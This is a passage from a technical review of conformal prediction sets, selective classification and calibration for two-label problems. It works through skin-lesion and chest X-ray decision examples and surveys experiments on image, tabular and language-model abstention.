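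The conformal recipe doesn't use c, so it doesn't provide a way to choose the best α. For this classifier, the best α is 1.2 percent at c = 0.1, 6.2 percent at c = 0.3 and 12.2 percent at c = 0.5. A clinic that knew its error rates could calculate the best α, but it would have to recalculate whenever its mix of patients changed. If the hardest group doubled to 300 lesions and the middle group shrank to 100, the best α at c = 0.3 would fall from 6.2 to 3.2 percent. The cost-based rule would still refer every lesion whose top label has a probability below 0.7, but it needs probabilities that are close to calibrated.

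### Scoring a set that contains both labels

To compare set-valued classifiers with ordinary ones, researchers must score both-label sets. Much of this work concerns credal classifiers, which use many probability distributions instead of one and return every label they cannot rule out. A common score, discounted accuracy, gives a set of k labels 1/k points if it contains the true label and none otherwise, so a both-label set always earns 0.5.

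*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this score from a betting game, which works as follows with two labels.

1. A betting house accepts bets on single labels only and pays 1 for a correct bet.
2. A classifier that cannot choose between the labels bets on "malignant" with probability σ and on "benign" otherwise.
3. If a share θ of such lesions is malignant, the expected payment is σθ + (1−σ)(1−θ).
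4. The house may assume whichever θ is worst for the classifier, which leaves the smaller of σ and 1−σ. The classifier does best with σ = 0.5, which earns 0.5 whatever θ is.

A both-label set is therefore worth as much as a coin toss. Under this score, a set-valued classifier can beat one that always gives its top label only if the top label does worse than chance on the undecided inputs. For the 1,000 lesions at α = 5 percent, the sets score 845 points, 740 from correct single labels and 105 from both-label sets. Always giving the top label scores 878.

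#### The two doctors

Zaffalon and colleagues argue that discounted accuracy is too harsh on predictions that admit ignorance. They compare a physician who always names every possible disease with one who always names a single disease at random. Both have the same discounted accuracy, yet the physician who admits ignorance "delivers what he promises". *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) applies the argument to a hospital whose profit is proportional to discounted accuracy. "Doctor vacuous", who always returns both "healthy" and "diseased", brings in 0.5 on every visit. "Doctor random" brings in 1 or 0 with equal chance. The average is the same, so a risk-averse manager should prefer doctor vacuous.

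A risk-averse manager has a concave utility function u, meaning that each extra unit of profit adds less utility than the one before. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then a both-label set has utility u(0.5), which is above the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. Zaffalon and colleagues set u(0.5) to 0.65 and consider anything from 0.6 to 0.8 reasonable. Corani and Antonucci use 0.65 and 0.8 as the ends of the range. The F1 score, a measure from information retrieval, gives a both-label set 0.67.

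If one classifier always gives one label and is right 75 percent of the time, and another gives the correct label for half the inputs and returns both labels for the rest, both have a discounted accuracy of 0.75. Any risk-averse manager should prefer the second because its rewards vary less. Zaffalon and colleagues show that, whenever two classifiers have equal discounted accuracy on a two-label problem, the one that returns both labels more often has less variable rewards and is therefore preferable to such a manager.

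#### Does the argument hold for conformal sets?

Let v be the value that the evaluator assigns to a both-label set. Replacing a top label with both labels raises the score only if v is higher than the top label's accuracy on those inputs. (Zaffalon and colleagues print this condition with the inequality reversed, but their results follow the correct version.) The top label's accuracy is 66 percent on the 210 lesions that get both labels at α = 5 percent. The sets score 876.5 points with v = 0.65 and 908 with v = 0.8, compared with 878 for the top label alone.

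Later work treats this as a preference that should be stated. The 2012 journal version, *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, describes the score as having an objective component and one that reflects the decision maker's risk aversion. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) likewise lets users set the trade-off between accuracy and precision when they compare point predictions, probability distributions and sets.

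The two doctors differ only in how much their results vary, and this matters less as the number of patients grows. Zaffalon and colleagues work this out for a manager with utility log(1 + x), where x is the total reward over m patients. With two labels, doctor vacuous's advantage is approximately

m / (8(m/2 + 1)²).

It is 0.056 for one patient, peaks at 0.063 for two, and falls to 0.005 for 100 patients and 0.0005 for 1,000. Over 1,000 visits, doctor random earns 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A patient awaiting one diagnosis has reason to care about variance, but a hospital that sees thousands of patients has very little reason to.

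The argument also assumes that the alternative to returning both labels is a random guess. This is nearly true for credal classifiers, which return both labels when the more likely label depends on the starting assumptions.

- In simulations by Zaffalon and colleagues, an ordinary classifier was right on 64 percent of the undecided inputs when it had 25 training examples and on 54 percent when it had 100.
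- Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, predicted where Alpine marmots dig burrows, a two-label problem, and found that the ordinary method was almost a random guesser on the undecided locations.
- Across 40 datasets, many with more than two labels, Corani and Antonucci found that the accuracy of two ordinary classifiers dropped from 83 and 82 percent on the other inputs to 52 and 47 percent on the undecided ones.

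Conformal prediction, by contrast, can return both labels even when the classifier clearly prefers one. On the 1,000 lesions, the classifier's top label is right for 60 percent of the both-label sets at α = 10 percent, 66 percent at 5 percent and 78 percent at 1 percent. So valuing a both-label set at 0.65, which suits a credal classifier, is too generous to conformal sets when α is small.

Much of doctor vacuous's appeal is that the patient can see someone else, which a referral cost captures directly. If a right answer earns 1 and a referral costs c, a both-label set is worth 1 − c, so a value of 0.65 corresponds to a referral cost of 0.35, and 0.8 to 0.2. Discounted accuracy corresponds to a cost of 0.5, at which referring is no better than guessing. A hospital that knows its referral costs can use that figure and leave risk aversion out of the calculation.

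Mortier and Waegeman (2019) use the class probabilities to choose the set with the highest expected utility, without fixing a miss rate in advance. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of labels, so the method needs efficient algorithms when there are many labels. With two labels, it returns both when the top label's probability is below v, which is again Chow's rule with c = 1 − v.

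### Sets for an agent who prepares for the worst

The strongest defence of prediction sets starts from a different goal. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider an agent who wants a result that is good enough with high probability and cares less about the average. For each input x, the agent chooses an action a(x) and a guaranteed level of utility ν(x), such that

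Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

and tries to make the average of ν(X) as high as possible. In finance, the level of utility that an action reaches with probability 1 − α is known as its value at risk.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that if this agent knows only the prediction sets and their coverage, and α is below 0.5, its best policy against the least favourable distribution is the max-min rule. Under this rule, the agent finds each action's lowest utility over the labels in the set and takes the action whose lowest utility is highest. They also prove that even an agent who knows the full distribution of the data can reach the optimum by applying this rule to suitably designed sets, so the agent loses nothing by relying on sets.

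#### Treat, wait or test

One of their examples assigns utilities to decisions about chest X-rays. The table shows two of its four conditions and three of its four actions.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Worst case for {normal, pneumonia} | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The max-min rule picks no action for {normal} and antibiotics for {pneumonia}. For {normal, pneumonia}, the worst-case utilities are 0, 2 and 4, so the rule picks more tests, with a utility of at least 4 whichever condition the patient has. In this example, the both-label set leads to a definite and sensible action.

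An agent who maximises expected utility would never order the tests. If the probability of pneumonia is p, taking no action is worth 10 − 10p on average, antibiotics are worth 2 + 8p and tests are worth 4 + 3p. Taking no action is best up to p = 44 percent, and antibiotics are best above that. Tests come closest at 44 percent, where they are worth 5.3 and the other two options are worth 5.6.

The gap between the two agents can be large. Suppose each patient's set contains the true condition with at least 90 percent probability. A patient with a 12 percent chance of pneumonia then gets {normal, pneumonia}, and the max-min agent orders tests, which are worth 4.4 on average, although doing nothing would be worth 8.8. At a 9 percent chance, the set shrinks to {normal} and the agent does nothing. The choice of α determines the probability at which the agent switches.

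The two agents act more alike if the utilities reflect how bad it is to miss a case of pneumonia. If taking no action for a patient with pneumonia has a utility of −50 instead of 0, the expected-utility agent orders tests when p is between 9.5 and 40 percent. It starts testing at almost the same point as the max-min agent with α = 10 percent, but that point follows from utilities that a clinic can inspect and revise.

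The same point applies to the X-ray experiment of Kiyani and colleagues, which used all four conditions. An agent that maximised expected utility with calibrated probabilities had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for over 60 percent of COVID-19 patients. The risk-averse method at α = 2 percent cut this share to below 10 percent, while average utility fell by less than 5 percent. In their utilities, choosing no action instead of tests loses 8 points for a patient with COVID-19, and testing a healthy patient loses 6. A clinician who finds a 60 percent miss rate unacceptable would probably set these two losses much further apart, and the expected-utility agent would then test more patients.

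#### When the worst case says too little

The max-min rule is useful only when some action is tolerable under both labels. If the doctor could only give antibiotics or do nothing, following the rule would mean giving antibiotics to every patient with a both-label set, including one with a 12 percent chance of pneumonia. If the only choice is which label to name, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both answers have a worst case of 0, so the rule ranks them equally.

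If the agent can also refer the patient, at a loss of c, an agent following the rule refers every both-label set for any c below 1, because 1 − c is greater than 0. Designing the sets around the agent's utilities does not change this. For the 1,000 lesions at α = 5 percent, the highest average guarantee comes from answering the easiest 790 and referring the other 210, whether the loss from a referral is 0.1 or 0.9. At 0.9, the total loss is 239, about twice that of always answering. An agent who wants guarantees at the 95 percent level would accept this, but most clinics choose α by convention, so their α probably does not express that preference.

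Value at risk also ignores how bad the remaining 5 percent of cases are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address this by minimising expected loss in the worst case that the coverage guarantee allows. For a set S and an action a, this worst-case expected loss is

(worst loss inside S) + α × (worst loss outside S − worst loss inside S),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The agent picks the action with the lowest total.

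Suppose a needless biopsy has a loss of 1, a missed cancer has a loss of L, and correct decisions have no loss. For the set {benign}, clearing the patient has a worst-case expected loss of αL, and a biopsy has a worst-case expected loss of 1. If α is 5 percent and L is more than 20, the agent therefore biopsies a lesion labelled {benign}. The max-min rule would clear the patient for any L.

The set {benign, malignant} contains every label, so the second term drops out and the rule reduces to the max-min rule. Under both theories, the best action is therefore the same for every both-label set, whether the chance of cancer is 25 or 75 percent.

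The optimality result of Wang and Dobriban assumes that the set contains the true label with probability 1 − α for each input, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. The difference matters for the single-label sets in the middle group of the 1,000 lesions, where 20 percent of the labels are wrong. If L = 10 and such a lesion is labelled {benign}, the rule at α = 5 percent compares a loss of 0.5 for clearing the patient with 1 for a biopsy, and clears the patient. The true expected losses are 2 for clearing and 0.8 for a biopsy. Wang and Dobriban also design sets to suit the decision. In their experiments, these sets reduced critical mistakes, especially where errors outside the set caused large losses.

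### Several ways to use the same set

A risk-averse agent can use the max-min rule to decide what to do. Hullman and colleagues show that an agent who wants the best average result has no such rule, because a set doesn't show how likely each of its labels is. They describe several strategies people might follow. With two labels, these strategies can lead to opposite decisions about the same lesion.

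Suppose a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy, so a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 20 percent. Ten percent of the clinic's lesions are malignant, but 40 percent of past lesions that got both labels were. A new lesion has a 15 percent chance of being malignant and gets the set {benign, malignant}.

| What the doctor does with the set | Chance of cancer used | Decision |
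|---|---|---|
| Checks whether it contains their own diagnosis | Their own estimate | Unchanged |
| Combines it with the clinic's overall cancer rate | 10% | No biopsy |
| Treats the labels in it as equally likely | 50% | Biopsy |
| Looks up past outcomes for both-label sets | 40% | Biopsy |
| Prepares for the worst case | None | Biopsy |
| Uses the calibrated probability instead | 15% | No biopsy |

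Hullman and colleagues cite an image-labelling study in which some participants chose a label and then checked whether the prediction set contained it. With two labels, a diagnosis checked this way against a set containing both will always pass, whether it is right or wrong.

The overall cancer rate is no better as a guide. In the strategy that Hullman and colleagues formalise, the doctor spreads 1 − α of the probability over the labels in the set, in proportion to how common they are, and α over the labels outside it. When the set contains both labels, their proportions don't change, so the doctor's estimate is the clinic's overall cancer rate, the same as it would be without the classifier.

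The best use of the set alone is to look up past outcomes, but this requires records of how often lesions with each kind of set turned out to be malignant, which the coverage guarantee does not provide. Sets can also help a doctor who faces 1,000 possible conditions concentrate on a few, but with two labels there is nothing to narrow down.

Hullman and colleagues point out that people may also misuse an uncertainty measure whose ideal use is well defined, and that risk aversion may be a reasonable assumption in medicine. They do not conclude that people should avoid prediction sets.

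### How much information the set size carries

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, measure what is lost in reducing a probability to a set. They give each set a loss equal to its size, plus 1/λ if it misses the true label, for a λ between 0 and 1. The best set under this loss contains every label with a probability of at least λ. At a given λ, the value of a new piece of information, such as a second photograph, is how much it lowers the expected loss. Zhang and Bates prove that this value, averaged over all λ from 0 to 1, equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

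Calibration fixes the single λ that conformal prediction uses. With enough data and a good model, information reduces the average set size by about its value near that λ. Information that matters only at other values of λ leaves the sets unchanged.

Suppose a second photograph changes a 50 percent chance of malignancy to either 40 or 60 percent. The more likely label is then right 60 percent of the time instead of 50. If λ is 0.34, as with the threshold of 0.66 for the 19 calibration lesions, the set contains both labels before and after the photograph, so its size does not reflect the improvement. The photograph's mutual information with the diagnosis is 0.020 nats, all of which comes from values of λ between 0.4 and 0.6. A photograph that moved the chance to 30 or 70 percent would leave only one label in the set in either case.

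A clinic that uses set size to decide which test to add may choose badly if its decisions depend on a different probability than set size does. Zhang and Bates found that set size and mutual information can rank features differently.

### Showing the probability instead

A calibrated probability is enough for an agent who maximises expected utility. As Kiyani and colleagues note, no other way of turning a calibrated forecast into actions has a higher expected utility than acting as if the forecast were correct. According to *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026), when the environment is known, an agent who cares about average outcomes needs the probabilities, while a risk-averse agent can act on the worst case in a prediction set.

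Users with different losses can also work from the same calibrated probabilities. Two hospitals with referral losses of 0.1 and 0.3 could apply different cut-offs to them, but would need prediction sets at different values of α. With the plain score, a user can compute the set from the probabilities and the threshold, but can't recover the probabilities from a both-label set.

A calibrated probability can be uninformative too. Simeone gives the example of a predictor that ignores the input and always outputs the overall frequency of each label. If one lesion in ten is malignant, a system that rates every lesion 0.10 malignant is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two lesions apart. Its output is still more useful to a doctor than a both-label set, because the doctor can weigh a 10 percent chance of malignancy against the downsides of a biopsy. In the coin-flip case, the calibrated output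 is 0.5 for every input, and an agent that loses little by referring a case would refer them all, including those that conformal prediction labels at random.

#### Limits on guaranteed calibration

Gupta and colleagues prove that calibration can have a guarantee as general as that of conformal prediction only if the classifier's output takes a limited number of values. They define a predictor f as approximately calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α, its output is within ε of the true frequency:

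|E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ≤ ε.

A good recalibration method should make ε shrink towards zero as the calibration set grows. Methods that fit a smooth curve to the scores, such as temperature scaling and Platt scaling, cannot guarantee this for every distribution.

The proof uses prediction sets. An approximately calibrated output gives an interval, from f(x) − ε to f(x) + ε, that contains the true frequency with probability at least 1 − α. If almost every input has its own score, lesions that each have a 50 percent chance of being malignant produce the same kind of data as a mixture of certainly malignant and certainly benign lesions. An interval that is valid in both situations must therefore contain the label itself, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. For lesions with a 50 percent chance of being malignant, an interval centred on 0.5 contains the label only if ε is at least 0.5, however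 much data there is.

Binning avoids this problem. The developer sorts the inputs into a fixed number of groups by score and reports the share of malignant lesions in each. With 1,000 calibration lesions in ten groups of 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives at least a 90 percent probability that all ten reported shares are within 16 percentage points of the true ones. The typical error is 5 points or less. Like set coverage, each share is an average, and lesions within a group may differ in risk. Methods such as temperature scaling may work well, but a developer has to check them on data from the clinic where they will be used.

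With two labels, prediction sets already sort inputs into {benign}, {malignant} and both. A hospital could take new labelled lesions, count how many in each group are malignant, and print that percentage next to the set. These three groups are coarse, but doctors would know whether "both" means a 15 or a 50 percent chance of cancer.

With two labels, there is also only one probability to calibrate, so the usual difficulty of calibrating many labels at once does not arise. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of labels, which is one reason to prefer prediction sets when there are many.

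#### What the doctor knows and the classifier does not

Calibration guarantees good decisions only if the doctor has no relevant information beyond what the classifier used. Hullman and colleagues stress that people often keep a human in charge because they expect the human to have such information. A doctor may know that a lesion has grown since last month or that the patient's mother had melanoma. A probability of 15 percent may be right on average for lesions that look like this one in a photograph but far too low for this patient. In the extreme case, the photograph carries no information and the doctor's knowledge settles the diagnosis, so following the classifier would mean ignoring that knowledge.

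Ideally, the doctor would get a probability that is correct given both the classifier's prediction and their own. This requires records of what doctors predicted before they saw the classifier's output, along with the eventual diagnoses. Without these records, doctors have to combine the two predictions themselves. A both-label set also leaves out the doctor's prediction, because its threshold reflects only the classifier's information, and it gives the doctor no probability to adjust.

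## Experiments on stored data: images, tables and language models

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from stored data. Researchers take examples with known labels, calibrate on some of them, and count prediction sets, answers and errors on the rest.

### How to score a system that may decline

When there are two possible labels, the most useful figure is the share of prediction sets that contain exactly one label at a given α. Average set size can mislead because an empty set and a set with both labels average one label, the same as two single-label sets.

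Evaluating an abstaining classifier requires both its answer rate and its error rate on the questions it answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why one figure is not enough. Suppose one model answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05 percent of all questions against 8 percent), and the second gives more right ones (72 percent against 4.95 percent). Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99 percent right on the 5 percent of questions where it is most confident. The models should therefore be compared at the same answer rate.

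Researchers therefore plot the error among answers against the answer rate. They sort the test inputs from most to least confident, let the system answer only the first, then the first two, and so on, and record the error each time. The area under this curve averages the error over all answer rates. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that this area gives too much weight to confident mistakes. For example, among the 19 calibration lesions, the classifier's most confident mistake, rated 0.83, ranks ninth and adds 0.044 to the area. If the classifier had rated that lesion 0.99, the mistake would rank first and add 0.187, more than four times as much.

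The proposed replacement counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs at each answer rate. With this measure, the same change in rating raises the mistake's contribution only from 0.030 to 0.053. The new area depends only on the classifier's accuracy and on how often its score ranks a right answer above a wrong one. It suits a developer who wants to compare scores, but a clinic that acts on the answers still needs to know what share of them are wrong.

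#### Inputs the system declined

When a system declines an input, its evaluator may never learn what it would have answered. A researcher who owns the model can look up its top label, but a clinic that buys predictions from a vendor cannot. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) treat these answers as missing data and ask how accurate the system would have been if it could not abstain. Their example is a customer who tries the free version of an image-labelling service, which sometimes declines, before paying for a version that always answers.

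They prove that nobody can estimate this accuracy if the system always declines certain inputs, because its hidden answers to them could be arbitrarily bad. Estimating it requires test data independent of the training data and a system that has at least a small chance of answering every input.

Suppose the vendor's system is undecided on 210 of the 1,000 lesions but still answers a randomly chosen one in ten of them, and gets 14 of those 21 right. Each of these answers represents ten lesions, so the estimate is 140 right out of 210. Adding the 740 right answers on the other lesions gives an estimated accuracy of 88.0 percent, close to the true 87.8 percent. Conformal sets normally fail the second condition because the basic method returns both labels for the same lesion every time.

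### Prediction sets on images and tables

#### The MAPIE tutorial

The MAPIE tutorial uses 4,000 artificial points from two overlapping clouds, one for each label. It trains a simple classifier on 1,400 of them, uses 300 to calibrate the probabilities and another 300 to set the conformal threshold, and tests on 2,000. The classifier is right on 89.1 percent of the test points.

The tutorial then lowers the confidence level, 1 − α, from 99 percent in steps of one point. Until the level falls below about 89 percent, every test point gets at least one label, and points near the border between the clouds get both. Below that level, some sets are empty. By the bounds derived earlier, an error rate of 10.9 percent means that at least 12 percent of points get both labels at the 95 percent level and between 9 and 18 percent get an empty set at the 80 percent level.

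MAPIE's developers advise against prediction sets for two-label problems and recommend calibrating the probabilities instead. The example supports this advice because its points differ in how close they lie to the border, and a calibrated probability shows this directly, unlike a prediction set.

#### Tumours and skin lesions

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, by Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, tests conformal prediction on two medical datasets.

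| | CAMELYON17 | HAM10K |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Small squares cut from tissue slides, with or without tumour | Skin lesions |
| Labels | 2 | 7 |
| Calibration images | 1,000 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 97.56% | 77.76% |

The experiments used the cumulative score and averaged results over five neural networks trained on each dataset, with ten calibration sets drawn for each network. When the test images came from the same source as the calibration images, set coverage matched its target on both datasets.

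Mehrtens and colleagues then grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment. The share of prediction sets with conditions from only one group fell as the confidence level rose, and most sets became uninformative. A set such as {nevus, melanoma} (an ordinary mole or a skin cancer) rules out five conditions, but a doctor cannot tell from it whether the lesion is malignant.

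This probably overstates the problem for a classifier built for two labels. If the researchers calibrated on seven conditions and then merged them into "benign" and "malignant", as their description suggests, the merged sets contain the correct label more often than the target requires. For a benign lesion, a set that contains the wrong benign condition but not the right one is a miss with seven labels but correct with two. Calibrating directly on the two merged labels would remove this excess coverage and return fewer both-label sets. The cumulative score also tends to produce more both-label sets than the plain score. On CAMELYON17, where the base error rate is only 2.4 percent, a 95 percent target doesn't require any both-label sets.

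With seven skin conditions, single-label sets contained the true condition more often than the target rate. Sets of two or three labels can also miss the true condition, and those misses count toward the allowed error rate α. This cannot happen with two labels when no sets are empty, because the error rate among single-label sets is then never below α.

Set coverage was above the target for nevi, which are harmless moles, and below it for every other condition, including melanoma.

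#### Certifying accuracy with 1,000 or 10,000 images

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification to anyone who wants more accurate answers. They also tested the threshold procedure from *Learn then Test* on the same networks. The accuracy it could guarantee rose at first as the system declined more images, then fell because too few answered calibration images remained to support a strong guarantee.

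On CAMELYON17, with 1,000 calibration images, the guaranteed accuracy stopped improving after the system had declined about 40 percent of images. With 10,000, it kept rising. The binomial limit shows why the number of calibration images matters. With a single cut-off, a failure probability of 1 percent and no mistakes, a developer can certify an error rate of at most 0.77 percent from 600 answers and 0.08 percent from 6,000. To certify that a classifier is wrong less than once in 1,000 answers, a hospital needs thousands of labelled images even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

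#### Images from other clinics

The CAMELYON17 images come from five clinics. The researchers trained on three and tested on the other two, where set coverage fell below its target. Coverage met the target again after they recalibrated on 1,000 images from the new clinics. Recalibration does not make the classifier more accurate, so if its error rate is higher at the new clinics, the new threshold can restore set coverage only by returning more both-label sets.

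Mehrtens and colleagues also changed the proportions of the two labels in the test set without changing the images, and coverage again missed its target. Suppose the sets miss the true label for 5 percent of benign lesions and 55 percent of malignant ones. If one lesion in ten is malignant, the overall miss rate is 10 percent. In a specialist clinic where three in ten are malignant, it is 20 percent with the same classifier and threshold. They suggest reweighting the calibration set when a hospital knows its own proportions, for example from past records. Calibrating each label separately would also protect against this change, but it would produce more sets containing both labels.

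#### Three tables and a limit on the answer rate

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues illustrated their formula for the error among single-label sets on three public datasets, accepting only single-label sets as answers.

| Dataset | Examples | Method |
|---|---|---|
| qsar-biodeg (whether a chemical biodegrades) | 1,055 | Distance to the nearest example with the same label, 100 training examples, 100 repeats |
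| spambase (whether an email is spam) | 4,601 | Random forest, 500 training and 500 calibration examples, 1,000 repeats |
| California Housing, recast as a two-label problem | 20,640 | Random forest, retrained after each of ten batches, 300 calibration examples |

On spambase, the system could reach very low error rates, but possibly only by rejecting more emails than a user would accept. On qsar-biodeg, at most about 40 percent of the prediction sets had a single label at any value of α, so the system rejected at least about 60 percent of the chemicals.

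The choice of score limits how many inputs can get a single label at the same α, because an input gets one only when α lies between its two p-values. With the plain score, setting α to the base error rate gives every input a single label. The distance score has no such α. For example, one chemical might have p-values of 0.80 and 0.50 and another 0.30 and 0.05. The first gets a single label when α is between 0.50 and 0.80 and the second when α is between 0.05 and 0.30, so no α gives both a single label. An abstaining classifier could avoid this limit by always naming the label with the higher p-value and ranking the chemicals by the gap between their two p-values.

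On the same dataset, two values of α sometimes gave the same rejection rate but different errors. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues advise choosing the smaller α, which always has the lower error.

#### Two classifiers, two kinds of uninformative set

*Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) applied 90 percent prediction sets to particle physics classifiers that sort jets (sprays of particles from a collision) into two types. Two of the classifiers, PFN and PFIN, performed poorly on heavy jets made of many particles. PFN often returned both labels for these jets, while PFIN more often returned neither. The paper interprets the two-label sets as ambiguity in the data and the empty sets as an inability to identify either type.

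Given the theory, the difference for the plain score may mean only that PFIN's error rate is below 10 percent and PFN's is above it.

### Language models: is this answer correct?

A language model that writes its own answers has no fixed list of labels. Some conformal methods sample several answers and return a set that contains an acceptable one with a chosen probability. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that these methods do not generally control the error among accepted answers.

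The alternative is to take the model's one answer and ask whether it is correct. This is a two-label problem, and a prediction set for it could be {correct}, {incorrect} or {correct, incorrect}. The system shows the answer if the set is {correct} and abstains in the other two cases, so the difference between those two doesn't matter.

#### A conformal method step by step

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the conformal method to the decision of whether to answer or abstain. The user chooses an answer rate *a* instead of a miss rate.

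1. Let the model answer n calibration questions, and give each answer an uncertainty score. A simple score is perplexity, which is low when the model assigned high probability to each word it wrote.
2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at rank ⌈a(n+1)⌉ as the threshold.
3. Show the answer to a new question if its score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise reply "I don't know". By the usual ranking argument, the system answers with a probability between a and a + 1/(n+1).
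4. Grade the calibration answers. Let c be the number of correct ones and k the number of those at or below the threshold. The chance that a correct answer passes the threshold is then at least k/(c+1).
5. Combine these with Bayes' rule to get a lower limit on the share of shown answers that are correct:

P(correct | answered) ≥ [k/(c+1)] / [a + 1/(n+1)] × c/n.

Suppose there are 999 calibration questions, the model gets 600 right, and the user wants it to answer half. The threshold is the 500th score. If 400 of the 500 answers that pass are right, the limit is (400/601)/0.501 × (600/999), or 79.8 percent.

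The first guarantee, on the answer rate, holds for any score as long as the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions and no two scores tie. The second is weaker than it looks because step 5 treats c/n, the observed share of correct answers, as the model's true chance of being right, which exchangeability supports only on average over calibration sets. In the example, the limit almost equals the share of correct answers among those that passed (400/500, or 80 percent). It therefore has hardly any safety margin, and the true share would fall below it for nearly half of all calibration sets. The exact binomial limit, with a failure probability of 10 percent, is about 77.5 percent.

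The limit rises as the score gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues therefore built a score from the model's internal activity. It measures how much the layers thought to store factual knowledge contribute to each word, how far they turn the model's internal representation, and how closely the result resembles the pattern for correct answers. A separate program learns from graded answers how to combine these measurements with the model's own confidence.

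The experiments tested the score with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets covering general knowledge, science, common sense and school mathematics, using 1,000 random splits into calibration and test questions. On average, 75.0 percent of the shown answers were correct, the highest figure among the methods compared. With Gemma-3-4B, the new score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 71 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 53 to 71 percent for perplexity. On school mathematics, perplexity was barely better than chance.

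#### Certifying the error among answers

A user who wants to control the error rate among answers can use the binomial procedure described earlier, which picks the most permissive cut-off with a certified error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, by Dong and Shinnou, applied this procedure to seven language models. The score was semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. The table shows results for a 5 percent target on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, over 100 random splits. The answer rates and errors are averaged only over the splits in which some cut-off passed.

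| Model | Base error rate | Least possible abstention | Splits with no certified cut-off | Answer rate | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 12% | 0 | 66.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 23% | 0 | 39.1% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 31% | 86 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | 38% | 100 | None | None |

The third column uses a lower bound on the abstention rate cited in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of systems that turn questions into database queries. With a perfect score, a system would abstain only on questions it would get wrong. If its base error rate is e and it abstains on a share r of questions, it still answers a share e − r wrongly. That share may be at most α(1 − r), so r must be at least (e − α)/(1 − α). Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 61 percent of questions, compared with the 23 percent needed with a perfect score, because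 semantic entropy only partly separates right answers from wrong ones.

The results for Vicuna-13B show a weakness of the guarantee. In the 14 splits that produced a cut-off, the average error on test questions was 5.5 percent, above the target. The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad cut-off over all calibration sets, so a procedure that almost never returns a cut-off meets it easily. The few calibration sets that yield a certified cut-off tend to be those on which the model happened to do unusually well, so a certificate obtained only after many failed attempts deserves little trust.

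The published experiments also depart from the theorem's procedure by trying every calibration score as a cut-off, each at the full failure probability, instead of a list of cut-offs fixed in advance. Dong and Shinnou argue that this is justified because the error changes almost steadily with the cut-off, but the exact guarantee does not apply. In most cases the error still stayed below the target. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-14B had a base error rate of 8.8 percent and answered 99.9 percent of questions at a 10 percent target.

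#### Confident mistakes

Semantic entropy fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues studied this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one general-knowledge and two medical question sets. Many of Qwen3-4B's general-knowledge answers had entropy close to zero, and these included both right and wrong answers, so no entropy cut-off can separate them.

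The effect is largest at strict targets. With Ministral-8B on biomedical questions and entropy-based scores, the error among answers did not fall below 15 percent unless the model declined almost every question. When the researchers tuned a cut-off to a stricter target, the test error stayed well above that target. Part of any overshoot may come from the tuning rule, the same uncertified rule that often missed its target in Zhou and Wang's simulations.

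Phillips and colleagues added a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. Combining the probe's prediction with entropy lowered the achievable error and brought the test error closer to its target in most cases. The main exception was the hardest medical dataset, where the probe was unreliable.

#### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

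Some questions have no right answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence in its answer also detects such questions. Five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters each answered 240 to 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones but hardly separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, a classifier trained on confidence ranked the two correctly 54 to 67 percent of the time, while one trained on the model's internal activity did so 97 to 99 percent of the time.

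The second figure is too favorable, because the two kinds of question differ in style, and a classifier given only the words of the question reached 87 percent. On real questions from an internet forum, some with false premises, the internal signal reached 69 to 73 percent and confidence reached 50 to 58 percent.

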